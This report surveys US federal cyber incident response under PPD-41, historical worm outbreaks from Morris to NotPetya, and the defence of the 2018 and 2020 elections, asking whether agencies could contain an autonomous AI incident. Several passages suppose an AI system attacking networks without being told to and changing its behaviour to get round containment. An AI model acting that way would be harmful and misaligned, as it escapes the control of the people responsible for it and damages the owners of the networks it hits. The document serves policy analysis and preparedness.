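# Who responds to a major cyber incident: overlapping US agency roles, and whether they could cope with an autonomous AI system

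## Which agencies respond to a major cyber incident, and under what rules

In the United States, no single agency runs the response to a major cyber incident. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, helps victims protect and restore their systems and warns others at risk. The intelligence agencies share what they know about the attacker, and the military defends its own networks and sometimes lends people. The department responsible for the affected industry, such as the Department of Energy for power and fuel, provides expertise on how that industry works. White House staff settle disagreements. The network's owner, usually a company, does most of the containment, which means stopping an intrusion or failure from spreading.

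PPD-41, the presidential directive published by the White House as *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* on July 26, 2016, sets this division of labor. It does not mention artificial intelligence, but an autonomous AI incident (harmful network activity whose steps an AI system chooses without a person directing them) would still go to the same agencies under the same rules. Much then depends on who may act on which network, who can compel others to act, and how fast.

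### What each agency may do, and on whose networks

The FBI handles threat response, which means investigating an incident, identifying who is behind it and disrupting them. Its agents use ordinary criminal powers, chiefly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and they can ask a judge for a warrant to search or seize a server. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, contains the fullest public list of agency roles. The FBI's listed roles also include giving victims decryption tools, helping freeze stolen money and telling organizations about break-ins they may not have noticed. The Secret Service investigates computer-enabled financial crime alongside the FBI.

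CISA handles asset response, which means helping victims protect and restore their systems and warning others at risk. It can issue emergency directives to federal civilian agencies, which are binding orders to take a specific security step by a deadline. CISA describes its incident response teams as available to non-federal bodies "upon request", and it has no general power to make a company patch a server, disconnect one or let CISA staff in.

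The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secrets, can also give orders, but only over national security systems, which are government systems that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work. The *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*, a June 2026 White House memorandum numbered NSPM-12, allows the NSA's director to order an agency head to take "any lawful action" on such a system in response to a substantial threat, even if the threat is only suspected. This power covers a contractor's machines when the contractor runs the system for an agency, but not the systems of a hospital or a bank. NSA staff may not examine a government system for weaknesses without advising the chief information officer of the agency that owns or operates it.

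Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace, defends the Defense Department's network and leads both threat response and asset response there. It can help on civilian networks at home if a lead civilian agency asks and the Defense Department (which the current administration calls the Department of War) agrees, or if the President orders it to. It may also help defend against threats from abroad in circumstances that statutes specify. Governors can get military help more directly because they can use the National Guard under their own control.

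The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for intelligence support, which means building a shared picture of the threat. It coordinates what the intelligence agencies collect during an incident and seeks to have secret reports declassified or downgraded so that people outside government can read them. Under both the 2016 directive and the 2024 draft plan, the office does this work through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center.

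The next group is the sector agencies, officially called Sector Risk Management Agencies. The annex to PPD-41, included in the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), lists them for sixteen sectors. Treasury covers finance, the Department of Energy covers energy, Health and Human Services covers hospitals, and the Environmental Protection Agency covers water. Homeland Security covers ten of the sixteen, two of them jointly. In practice the role is mostly liaison. The Department of Energy's *Presidential Policy Directive 41* describes an office that coordinates the energy sector's response nationally and ensures that field representatives can work with each affected company. AI developers have no sector of their own on the 2016 list. The nearest fit is information technology, which would make Homeland Security their sector agency as well as the lead for asset response.

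### Why the government usually has to ask

Companies, hospitals and utilities own most of the networks that a serious incident would hit, and federal responders have no automatic right to log in to them. Usually, a company under attack asks for help and signs an agreement letting responders see its systems. If it refuses, the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant, which requires probable cause of a crime and a description of the machines to search. Some regulators can also order security measures, but only for companies in their industry and only as far as their statutes allow.

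The warrant route fits a human intruder better than software acting on its own. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. If an AI system broke into a network without being told to, prosecutors might still find that its operator had committed a crime, through action or inaction, but making that case could take longer than the intrusion lasted.

Under PPD-41, federal responders will "generally" defer to the victim on whether to tell other affected companies and the public, and they typically stay out of how a private victim manages the damage to its own business. CISA calls the response plan voluntary for everyone outside the federal government and gives non-federal victims the main responsibility for leading and paying for their own response. Many of these victims do not have to report an incident to CISA. A mandatory reporting rule for critical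 infrastructure was still under White House review on November 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026).

The government has stronger powers in a declared national emergency or a war. CISA's draft lists these powers only by name, including the Defense Production Act and the President's wartime powers over communications under section 606 of the communications statute. Private companies may defend their own networks but may not break into an attacker's. President Trump loosened that rule somewhat in August 2026, but only for operations that the government directs against transnational groups (Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*).

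### PPD-41, from definition to field office

The directive defines a cyber incident broadly, as any event on or conducted through a network that harms or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, the data they hold or the physical equipment they control. The event doesn't have to be malicious. The preamble lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as risks to the same infrastructure, and even a vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited may count. A faulty software update can therefore be a cyber incident, as can the actions of an AI agent that no one told to attack anything.

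A significant cyber incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to US national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Because the harm only has to be likely, officials can act before it occurs. They may also count related incidents together, so a hundred small intrusions with one cause can qualify even if none would alone. A breach of a federal agency's systems is automatically significant if it meets the government's test for a "major incident."

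During an incident, agencies carry out threat response, asset response and intelligence support at the same time. When the victim is a federal agency, it also leads a fourth line of effort, which covers keeping its services running, protecting privacy, meeting its legal duties and answering the press and Congress. A private company does the equivalent work when it is the victim, and the federal agency responsible for its sector coordinates the government's efforts to understand the effect on the business.

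The White House said it put the FBI in charge of threat response because significant incidents often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state. The FBI's tasks therefore include collecting evidence, attributing the attack, and finding chances to pursue and disrupt the attacker. In an autonomous AI incident, the attacker might be a program running in an American company's data center, and the most useful way to disrupt it might be to phone the company and ask it to switch the program off. Either the FBI or CISA could make that call, but PPD-41 does not assign it to either agency.

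Coordination happens at three levels. The Cyber Response Group coordinates policy. It is a White House committee of senior officials from the departments of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, as well as the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and others. It receives updates, resolves disputes from lower levels and sends recommendations to the deputies of the cabinet secretaries when it needs higher guidance. A temporary body, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG), coordinates operations. In the field, the FBI and Homeland Security staff dealing with the victim coordinate with the victim and with each other, sometimes from the victim's offices.

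### The severity scale

Officials rate incidents from 0 to 5 on a common scale, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or the lives of Americans |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
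| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May have an impact on them |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to have an impact on them |
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |

An incident is significant under PPD-41 if it reaches Level 3. Under the 2024 draft, parts of the national plan can take effect at Level 2. The agencies in the Cyber Response Group set the level by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they cannot agree.

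The ratings are judgments. CISA describes the scale as a qualitative baseline for discussion, and in late 2024 it still listed a national process for scoring incidents as something to be built. The agency that first learns of an incident must "rapidly" notify the others, but PPD-41 sets no specific deadline for that notice, for rating the incident or for convening a Cyber UCG. The deadlines in its annex are for administrative tasks: 90 days to write procedures, 180 days to submit a plan, and 30 days to report after a Cyber UCG dissolves.

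### What a Cyber UCG can and cannot do

The committee of cabinet secretaries, the committee of their deputies, and the Cyber Response Group can each order the formation of a Cyber UCG. One is also formed if any two agencies that normally sit in the Cyber Response Group, including the relevant sector agencies, request it. A Cyber UCG must be formed when a significant incident hits an infrastructure owner on Homeland Security's list of owners whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

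The group's core members are the lead agencies for threat response, asset response and intelligence support, plus the sector agency for any industry affected. Other federal agencies, state and local governments, foreign counterparts and companies may join as the incident requires. The 2024 draft seems more cautious and allows non-federal members only "in limited circumstances". Officials in the group agree on priorities, share intelligence and coordinate what they tell the public. The group dissolves when the response no longer requires more than one agency's powers or resources, or when the agencies no longer need their special surge procedures for threat and asset response. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review.

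The group cannot command its members. The White House wrote that it should produce unity of effort without altering "agency authorities or leadership, oversight, or command responsibilities". Each agency keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. If an incident has knocked out a government system that several agencies or the public rely on, the Office of Management and Budget and the lead agencies write a joint recommendation about restarting it, but the agency that owns the system decides.

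The separate Cyber Response and Recovery Act gives CISA somewhat more authority. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the Senate-confirmed White House official who coordinates cyber policy), may declare a "significant incident" if other resources look insufficient. CISA then coordinates the asset response of every federal agency and can draw on a dedicated fund. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it.

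### An example: ransomware in a hospital chain

Suppose ransomware, software that encrypts files so criminals can demand payment for the key, locks a hospital chain's records in several states overnight. Normally the chain makes the first call and can choose which agency to contact. The FBI asks victims to report to a local field office or its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It repeated this advice in the November 2026 campaign described in MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. CISA has its own web form and phone line. Whichever agency receives the report must tell the others.

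Sometimes the government learns of an attack before the victim does, perhaps because agents were already watching the criminals' servers. CISA lists notifying unaware victims as a job for both itself and the FBI, each "in coordination with" other federal bodies. Ideally, one agency calls the hospital and the other knows about it, but if they coordinate badly, the chain's night manager may get two calls with different advice, or none because each agency assumes the other has called.

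The FBI's and CISA's roles overlap again at the locked servers. FBI agents want copies of the disks as evidence, and perhaps time to trace the attackers while they are still connected. CISA's staff, if the hospital chain has asked for their help, want to close the security hole, restore systems and warn other hospitals, but the attackers may learn from a prompt warning that they have been noticed. PPD-41 calls for a balance among investigation, public safety and a quick return to normal, and none of the officials involved outranks the others. The chain owns the machines, so it decides when to wipe and rebuild them unless a court has ordered otherwise.

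Meanwhile, Health and Human Services works out how much care the region has lost. If hospitals are turning ambulances away, the ordinary disaster-response system handles that part of the emergency through its own coordination group. A Cyber UCG forms if the Cyber Response Group orders one, which a Level 3 rating may prompt it to do, or if the FBI and Health and Human Services ask for one. By then, the chain's own staff and contractors have probably been disconnecting systems for hours.

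### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The annex to PPD-41 ordered a working manual for the directive, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. Homeland Security presented a first draft in 2009, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, but finalized the plan only in 2016, after Obama issued the directive. The plan predates CISA, which Congress created in 2018.

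In its *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), CISA promised to finish updating the 2016 plan by the end of 2024. In December 2024 it released a draft instead, marked as not representing the government's final position. Public comment closed on February 14, 2025, and as of August that year the plan's official web page, CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered only the draft. No final version appears to have come out since, which leaves the 2016 plan in place. The draft lists a concept of operations for the Cyber UCG, covering how the group starts and who takes part, as follow-on work, although the 2016 annex had ordered such a document within 180 days.

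The rules for national security systems did change. Trump signed NSPM-12 on Friday, June 12, 2026, going by the date in *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* (Hernandez, 2026). It rescinds a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum, and re-establishes the committee that sets binding security requirements for these systems. Hernandez says the NSA's director heads the committee, but under NSPM-12 a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, with the NSA's director as one of four members. CISA's director is only an adviser. NSPM-12 also orders new standards for reporting incidents, in three steps of 60 days each. It does not change PPD-41, which is not among the documents it rescinds, and its closing section rules out any implied change to existing presidential directives.

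The future of PPD-41 itself had been uncertain since December 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the White House planned to reexamine it, along with NSPM-13, which governs who may launch cyber operations, and NSM-22, which covers the protection of critical infrastructure. The sources warned that the plans could change. The strategy that was to start this review was due in January. It came out on March 6, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

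No replacement for PPD-41 has come to light, so it appears to remain in force, though this is an inference rather than an official confirmation. A revision could be classified, as NSPM-13 is, but secret rules would be poorly suited to coordinating with companies.

CISA, which does the most civilian work under these rules, has shrunk. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) relays a Nextgov estimate that cuts affected roughly a third of its staff. CISA is now rebuilding, and *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a yearlong schedule for reviewing what the agency can do. The White House also left CISA off its new AI task force, which could hamper work with infrastructure operators, according to experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously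 missing* (Geller, 2026).

CISA's October 2026 strategy is also in tension with PPD-41, which covers incidents whatever their cause. In the strategy, CISA says it will "deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on finding and evicting adversaries. But the strategy also emphasizes consequences, so a damaging failure with no adversary behind it, including one in an AI system, might still get full attention. CISA has not announced which services it will deprioritize.

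## Fast-spreading worms, from Morris in 1988 to NotPetya in 2017

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without further instructions. Worms are the nearest historical precedent for an autonomous AI incident. Unlike a worm, whose author fixes its behavior in advance, an AI system can change its approach when something blocks it. Five outbreaks between 1988 and 2017 tested how quickly people could notice and stop a worm. The first three came before PPD-41, and the last two, WannaCry and NotPetya, came within a year after it.

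### Why worms spread fast and then slow down

Early in an outbreak, nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, so each copy of the worm infects new machines at a steady rate and the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals. As uninfected machines run out, more attempts reach machines that already carry the worm, and growth slows to a stop.

Most infections therefore come in the last few doublings. If defenders notice a worm when it has infected 1% of the vulnerable machines, it needs fewer than seven more doublings to infect them all. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes according to IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet*, so seven doublings took about four hours. Slammer, two years later, took one minute to double seven times.

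### Morris, November 1988

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to spread widely on the internet. It destroyed no data, but it kept reinfecting machines that already had it until they became too slow to use, which is how their operators noticed it. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, the worm reached up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centers. The usual estimate that this was a tenth of the internet rests on a guess that the network had about 60,000 machines.

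Nobody in government led the cleanup. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and other universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes, and GAO found that university experts had removed it from most sites within two days. They did much of this over the same network the worm was clogging. A friend of Morris's posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it arrived too late to help. Some administrators disconnected their sites, which kept out the worm but also blocked the fixes. The Defense Communications Agency shut the gateways between the military's network and the research network.

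GAO told Congress in *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) that the lack of a "security focal point" was one of the weaknesses that had helped the worm spread. Defense Department staff had reached a similar view, and wanted clearer responsibility for security on the two networks and a response organization developed jointly with the Commerce Department.

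Within weeks of the Morris worm, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the first computer emergency response team, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The center gave administrators one place to report an incident and get advice they could trust, but it had no power to give orders. Other countries set up their own teams on this model, and the US government's version, US-CERT, later became part of the Department of Homeland Security.

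Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but in 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The court ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access.

### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003 (about 12:30 a.m. in Washington). It exploited a flaw in database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that infections initially doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. When announcing the results, Moore and colleagues put the number of victims at 75,000 or more, "probably considerably more".

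Starting from one machine, a worm needs about 16 doublings to reach 75,000, since 2 to the 16th power is 65,536. At 8.5 seconds each, 16 doublings take 136 seconds. Twice as many infected machines would have added only 8.5 seconds, so the uncertainty about the total hardly matters here.

The leveling-off of growth is part of why Slammer needed up to ten minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable machines. In the standard model of this kind of growth, the number of infected machines, N, increases at a rate of rN(1 − N/V), where V is the number of vulnerable machines and r is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the doubling time. With Slammer's figures, N reaches 90% of V after about 165 seconds, only half a minute later than under pure exponential growth.

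Congestion explains more of the gap. Each copy sent out probes as fast as its connection allowed, and IT World Canada reported that together they were sending about 55 million a second by the third minute. By then parts of the internet had no spare capacity, and the copies were slowing each other's spread. The true time could also have been somewhat shorter, because "within ten minutes" is an upper limit.

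Slammer spread so fast that human response was ineffective, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). Network operators noticed the flood of traffic and blocked it over the following hours, which restored service but came too late to prevent most infections. The Department of Homeland Security had legally existed for one day, and most of its agencies did not join until March. An established department could hardly have done better, because ten minutes is barely enough time to get the right people on a call.

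Automatic defenses, the obvious alternative, would not be easy to make fast enough to be useful, according to researchers cited by Bradner (2003), a network engineer writing two weeks after the outbreak. The same researchers had already warned of worms that could hit most of their targets in under 15 minutes.

### Conficker, 2008–2009

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and gave defenders much more time. Infected machines mostly waited for instructions. Each day they tried to contact a new list of web addresses, and the worm's author could send them orders by registering any address on the list. Researchers worked out how to predict the lists and began registering or blocking the addresses first.

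This was manageable while the worm used 250 addresses a day, but a new version in March 2009 could generate 50,000 a day across more than a hundred domains, most of them national ones such as .uk. Blocking those needed the cooperation of the registries that run each domain, and no US official could give orders to a foreign registry. About two dozen technology and security companies, along with universities and institutes, had formed the Conficker Working Group to organize the defense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. The *Conficker Summary Review* (2010), written by staff at ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

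iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group's biggest success, in its own view, was keeping the worm's author from taking control of the infected machines. Its biggest failure was that it could not get those machines cleaned. The companies could block addresses centrally, but cleaning depended on each machine's owner. The group's director, Rodney Joffe, summed up the result in Help Net Security's *Conficker*: "The operation was a complete success, unfortunately the patient died". Nobody knew what the worm's author had planned, so it is hard to estimate how much harm the group prevented.

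Companies, researchers and registries did the work of containing the Conficker worm. Homeland Security later paid for a study of the effort, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), so that similar groups could learn from it.

### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry was ransomware that spread as a worm. It used a Windows flaw that the NSA had probably been first to find and exploit, according to Nextgov (2017), and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had made public. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organizations had not installed it or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it. On May 12, the worm hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Testimony summarized in JD Supra's *U.S. House Holds Hearing on WannaCry* put the total at over a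 million machines, with 7,000 infected in the first hour.

The first warnings reached Washington from abroad. Jeanette Manfra, then a senior cybersecurity official at Homeland Security, gave an hour-by-hour account in Federal News Network's *DHS’ 72-hour marathon to keep agencies, industry safe from WannaCry*:

| When | What happened in the US response |
| --- | --- |
| Friday, 7–8 a.m. | US-CERT gets reports from Asia |
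| Mid-morning | European response teams report infections |
| Midday | British hospitals are hit, and Homeland Security escalates |
| Within about two hours | The major internet providers are on the phone |
| Friday afternoon and evening | Federal agencies' technology chiefs join a call; staff add WannaCry's signatures to the government's intrusion detection systems |
| Friday night or early Saturday | The FBI and Homeland Security issue a joint technical alert |
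| Saturday morning | Homeland Security publishes a detailed analysis |

This was quick by government standards, but the worm had stalled before the joint alert went out. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, had noticed that copies of WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. Without being asked by any agency, he registered the address so that he could track infections. It turned out that each copy was programmed to stop if the address answered. The National Audit Office places this on Friday evening in Britain, which was still afternoon or early evening in Washington.

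WannaCry disrupted 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices, according to Tripwire's *WannaCry Affected 34% of NHS Trusts in England, Investigation Finds*. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. The National Audit Office estimated that hospitals canceled more than 19,000 appointments. It also found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had never rehearsed it locally, so at first it was unclear who should lead. Some staff lost their email and coordinated through personal phones. The department had received a warning about cyberattacks a year earlier but did not send a formal written reply until July 2017, two months after the attack. ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, then head of the audit office, as saying the health service could have prevented the attack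 with "basic IT security best practice".

WannaCry did relatively little damage in the United States, and accounts differ on why. Manfra gave some of the credit to years of work on getting agencies to patch faster. The security experts Nextgov cited gave much of it to the kill switch. Later figures from Kryptos Logic support the experts' explanation, at least outside government. In Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported*, the firm's chief executive, Salim Neino, said that the kill switch had stopped over 60 million infection attempts in about a month, some 7 million of them from the United States. The largest attempt began on June 8 at a well-funded East Coast hospital. A lot of American machines were apparently still vulnerable, and without the kill switch many of them would have lost their data.

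Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, made a similar concession in the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017). He praised the country's preparation but added, "Next time, we're not going to get so lucky." He also publicly blamed North Korea at the briefing, which took place on December 19, seven months after the attack.

### NotPetya, June 2017

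Six weeks later, on June 27, Russian military intelligence spread NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine use. It displayed a ransom demand, but its purpose was to destroy data. Attackers had already sent other malware through M.E.Doc's updates in May, according to CrowdStrike's *Lessons Learned From Successive Use of Offensive Cyber Operations Against Ukraine*.

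NotPetya used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also stole passwords, so it could reach machines that had the patch. It spread worldwide through the internal networks of multinationals with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk, the subject of Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), had to rebuild thousands of servers and estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. A widely quoted White House estimate put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

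No outsider found a way to switch NotPetya off everywhere. Companies contained it by disconnecting their own networks, often after it had wiped much of what it could reach. Homeland Security published its main technical alert on July 1, four days after the attack began, and Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers on July 4.

Public attribution came on February 15, 2018, almost eight months after the attack. The White House statement, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Sanctions for NotPetya?*, blamed the Russian military for "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Other governments joined the attribution, which one security executive called rare in Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). The delay mattered for diplomacy and sanctions but probably not much for containment, because knowing who had written the program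 would not have helped Maersk's staff stop it.

### Did the government use PPD-41 in 2017?

The government used at least part of PPD-41 in its response to WannaCry, contrary to a common claim that it did not invoke the directive for either attack. The directive requires agencies to follow "enhanced coordination procedures" when a significant cyber incident exceeds their standing capacity. Manfra said her department had started these procedures on May 12, and Federal News Network described this as one of their first uses. Health and Human Services, the sector agency for hospitals, put its operations center on alert, the first time it had mobilized that way over a cyberattack, according to Health Data Management's *HHS center for cyber threat sharing helped lead response to malware attack*.

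The claim could still be right about the Cyber UCG, the temporary body that joins the lead agencies. There is no public record of one for WannaCry or NotPetya, but this is weak evidence because officials may have used the group without saying so. CyberScoop's *White House activates cyber emergency response under Obama-era directive*, from December 2020, cites an unnamed source who said officials had used it several times since January 2017 and rarely acknowledged it. The source did not say for which incidents. There is no public sign of the enhanced procedures for NotPetya either, so the question remains open.

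A Cyber UCG probably would not have changed either outcome, because someone still had to act on the infected networks. Christopher Krebs, who later became CISA's first director, said at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Roles and Responsibilities* (2017) that settling the legal agreement with a victim could take from hours to a week.

### What limited each outbreak

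The Morris worm was limited by its design. It carried no destructive code, and people noticed it early because it reinfected the same machines. GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. Slammer didn't damage data either, and it stopped growing because it ran out of vulnerable machines and network capacity. NotPetya was highly destructive, but it spread mainly inside the networks it had entered, so most companies with no connection to Ukraine weren't infected.

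Luck helped limit WannaCry's spread, since Hutchins did not know what registering the address would do. Conficker was the only one of these worms limited mainly by coordinated action, and the defenders had months to organize.

Patching helped more than any emergency measure because it did not depend on anyone reacting in time. Fixes for the flaws behind Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry existed before the outbreaks. In testimony to the House, Manfra (2018) said that WannaCry and NotPetya had both used known flaws and that earlier scanning had helped federal agencies find flaws in their own systems. Patching was a limited defense against NotPetya, because passwords taken from one unpatched machine could give it access to many patched ones.

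Defenders beat Conficker and WannaCry by finding a fixed behavior and exploiting it. An autonomous AI system might be harder to stop this way, because it could change its behavior in response. But a capable AI model needs powerful computers, so it has fewer places to run than a worm, which can run on almost any machine it infects.

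## The defense of the 2018 and 2020 US elections

Unlike worm attacks, elections fall on dates known years ahead, and after Russia interfered in 2016, federal and state officials used that time to prepare.

### The failure of 2016

In 2016, Russian military intelligence hacked Democratic Party computers and released what it stole, while the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Russian hackers also probed the systems that states use to run elections. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) covers this probing in its first volume. According to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2019), the activity lasted from at least 2014 into at least 2017, and the committee saw no evidence that anyone had changed a vote or manipulated a voting machine.

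The committee also concluded that Russia had exploited the "seams" between federal agencies and the states. Homeland Security and the FBI warned states in the summer and fall of 2016, but the warnings contained too little information, according to *READ*, a Washington Examiner article on the committee's findings. Homeland Security did not tell election officials in 21 states that Russian hackers had targeted them until September 2017.

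Many state officials did not want the Department of Homeland Security's help. The Constitution largely leaves elections to the states, and some officials suspected that federal assistance would lead to federal control. In January 2017, Jeh Johnson, the outgoing Homeland Security secretary, designated election systems as critical infrastructure, alongside sectors such as energy and water. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states, opposed the move. The designation gave election offices priority for federal help but gave Homeland Security no power over them.

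### What officials built for 2018 and 2020

In his Senate testimony, *Examining Irregularities in the 2020 Election*, former CISA director Krebs (2020) described winning over the states as "long and often contentious" work. His staff set up councils where federal, state and local officials and voting machine companies planned together. CISA also placed security advisers around the country. They found the same weaknesses, such as outdated software, so often that they could predict them before an inspection.

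An information-sharing center for election offices, the EI-ISAC, opened in 2018. When one office saw an attack, the center could warn the others. All 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions had joined by that year's midterms. By 2020, every state also had Albert sensors, which watch network traffic for malicious software and for contact with internet addresses that attackers are known to use. These sensors are less useful against an attacker who uses new tools and addresses.

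Congress paid for states to replace paperless voting machines. The share of votes with a paper record rose from about 80% in 2016 to between 92% and 95% in 2020, as Krebs told the Senate. Paper records let officials check a count that someone claims to have hacked, though they don't keep hackers out.

The military's part began in July 2018, when General Paul Nakasone, head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, formed the Russia Small Group with 75 to 80 people from the two organizations. Its successor, the Election Security Group, worked on every national election from 2020 through 2024. The successor group's staff shared intelligence and launched operations against foreign trolls, according to Mediafax's *Ordin fără precedent înaintea alegerilor din SUA*, a Romanian report based on one by CNN.

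### The 2018 operation against the Internet Research Agency

On the day of the 2018 midterms, and for about a day afterward, Cyber Command blocked the Internet Research Agency's internet access. Unnamed officials described the operation in a Washington Post story that the Los Angeles Times (2019) also ran. They said the aim was to stop Russian trolls from casting doubt on the results during the count. Since October, US operatives had also been messaging the trolls and Russian military hackers to tell them that their real names were known. A presidential order from August 2018 and a new defense law had made such operations easier to approve.

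The operation evidently caused some disruption, since officials said the trolls had complained to their system administrators. Its effect on the election is much less clear. Nakashima (2019) reports in *U.S. Cyber Force Credited With Helping Stop Russia From Undermining Midterms* that Mike Rounds, a Republican, suggested at a Senate hearing that the trouble-free vote was no coincidence. He later said that without Cyber Command there would have been "some very serious cyber incursions".

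Buchanan (2019), in *What to Make of Cyber Command's Operation Against the Internet Research Agency*, doubted this, because hackers would almost certainly have broken in months before Election Day. He offered three explanations for Russia's quiet year. Russia may have relied on the Internet Research Agency alone, which Cyber Command then blocked. It may have planned a wider campaign, which Cyber Command stopped through operations that remain secret. Or it may have chosen to hold back, perhaps to save its effort for 2020. Buchanan thought public information could not settle the question, and nothing that has come out since appears to settle it.

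Cyber Command also had an unusually easy target. It knew its opponent and had months to prepare, and the disruption only had to last two days.

### The threatening emails of October 2020

The Iranian operation of 2020 began with a theft that defenders missed. Between September 29 and October 17, hackers copied voter registration data from at least one state's website, according to *Iranian Advanced Persistent Threat Actor Identified Obtaining Voter Registration Data*, an October 30 advisory from CISA and the FBI. The Justice Department's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged for Cyber-Enabled Disinformation and Threat Campaign*, which announced charges in 2021, said that the hackers had tried to break into about 11 state sites and had stolen more than 100,000 voters' records.

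Posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, the hackers then emailed tens of thousands of registered Democrats and threatened to hurt them if they did not vote for President Trump. They also circulated a fake video of someone breaking into voter databases and forging overseas ballots.

Few exact times are public, but three accounts give the order of events: CyberScoop's *Why the US was so fast to blame Iran for voter intimidation*; a Reuters investigation in The Algemeiner, *'Dumb Mistake' Exposed Iranian Hand Behind Fake Proud Boys US Election Emails* (2020); and a review by two Stanford researchers, Cable and Thiel, *Analysis of Wednesday's foreign election interference announcement*.

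| When | What happened | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, October 20 | Voters receive the emails, and the news site Motherboard reports on them | CyberScoop |
| Soon after | CISA posts a note on Rumor Control, its new website for correcting election falsehoods, explaining that ballots are secret | Krebs |
| Tuesday evening | Two Twitter accounts start posting links to the video | The Algemeiner |
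| Within hours | Intelligence officials, Google and Microsoft begin studying computer code visible in the video | The Algemeiner |
| Wednesday, October 21 | More emails arrive, now linking to the video, and CISA starts two more notes for voters | Krebs |
| Wednesday afternoon | Stanford researchers alert CISA to an internet address that the video's makers failed to hide | Cable and Thiel |
| Wednesday | Federal officials brief state election officials and tell them to patch their websites | CyberScoop |
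| Wednesday evening | John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, blames Iran at a briefing that reporters learned of ten minutes earlier | CyberScoop |

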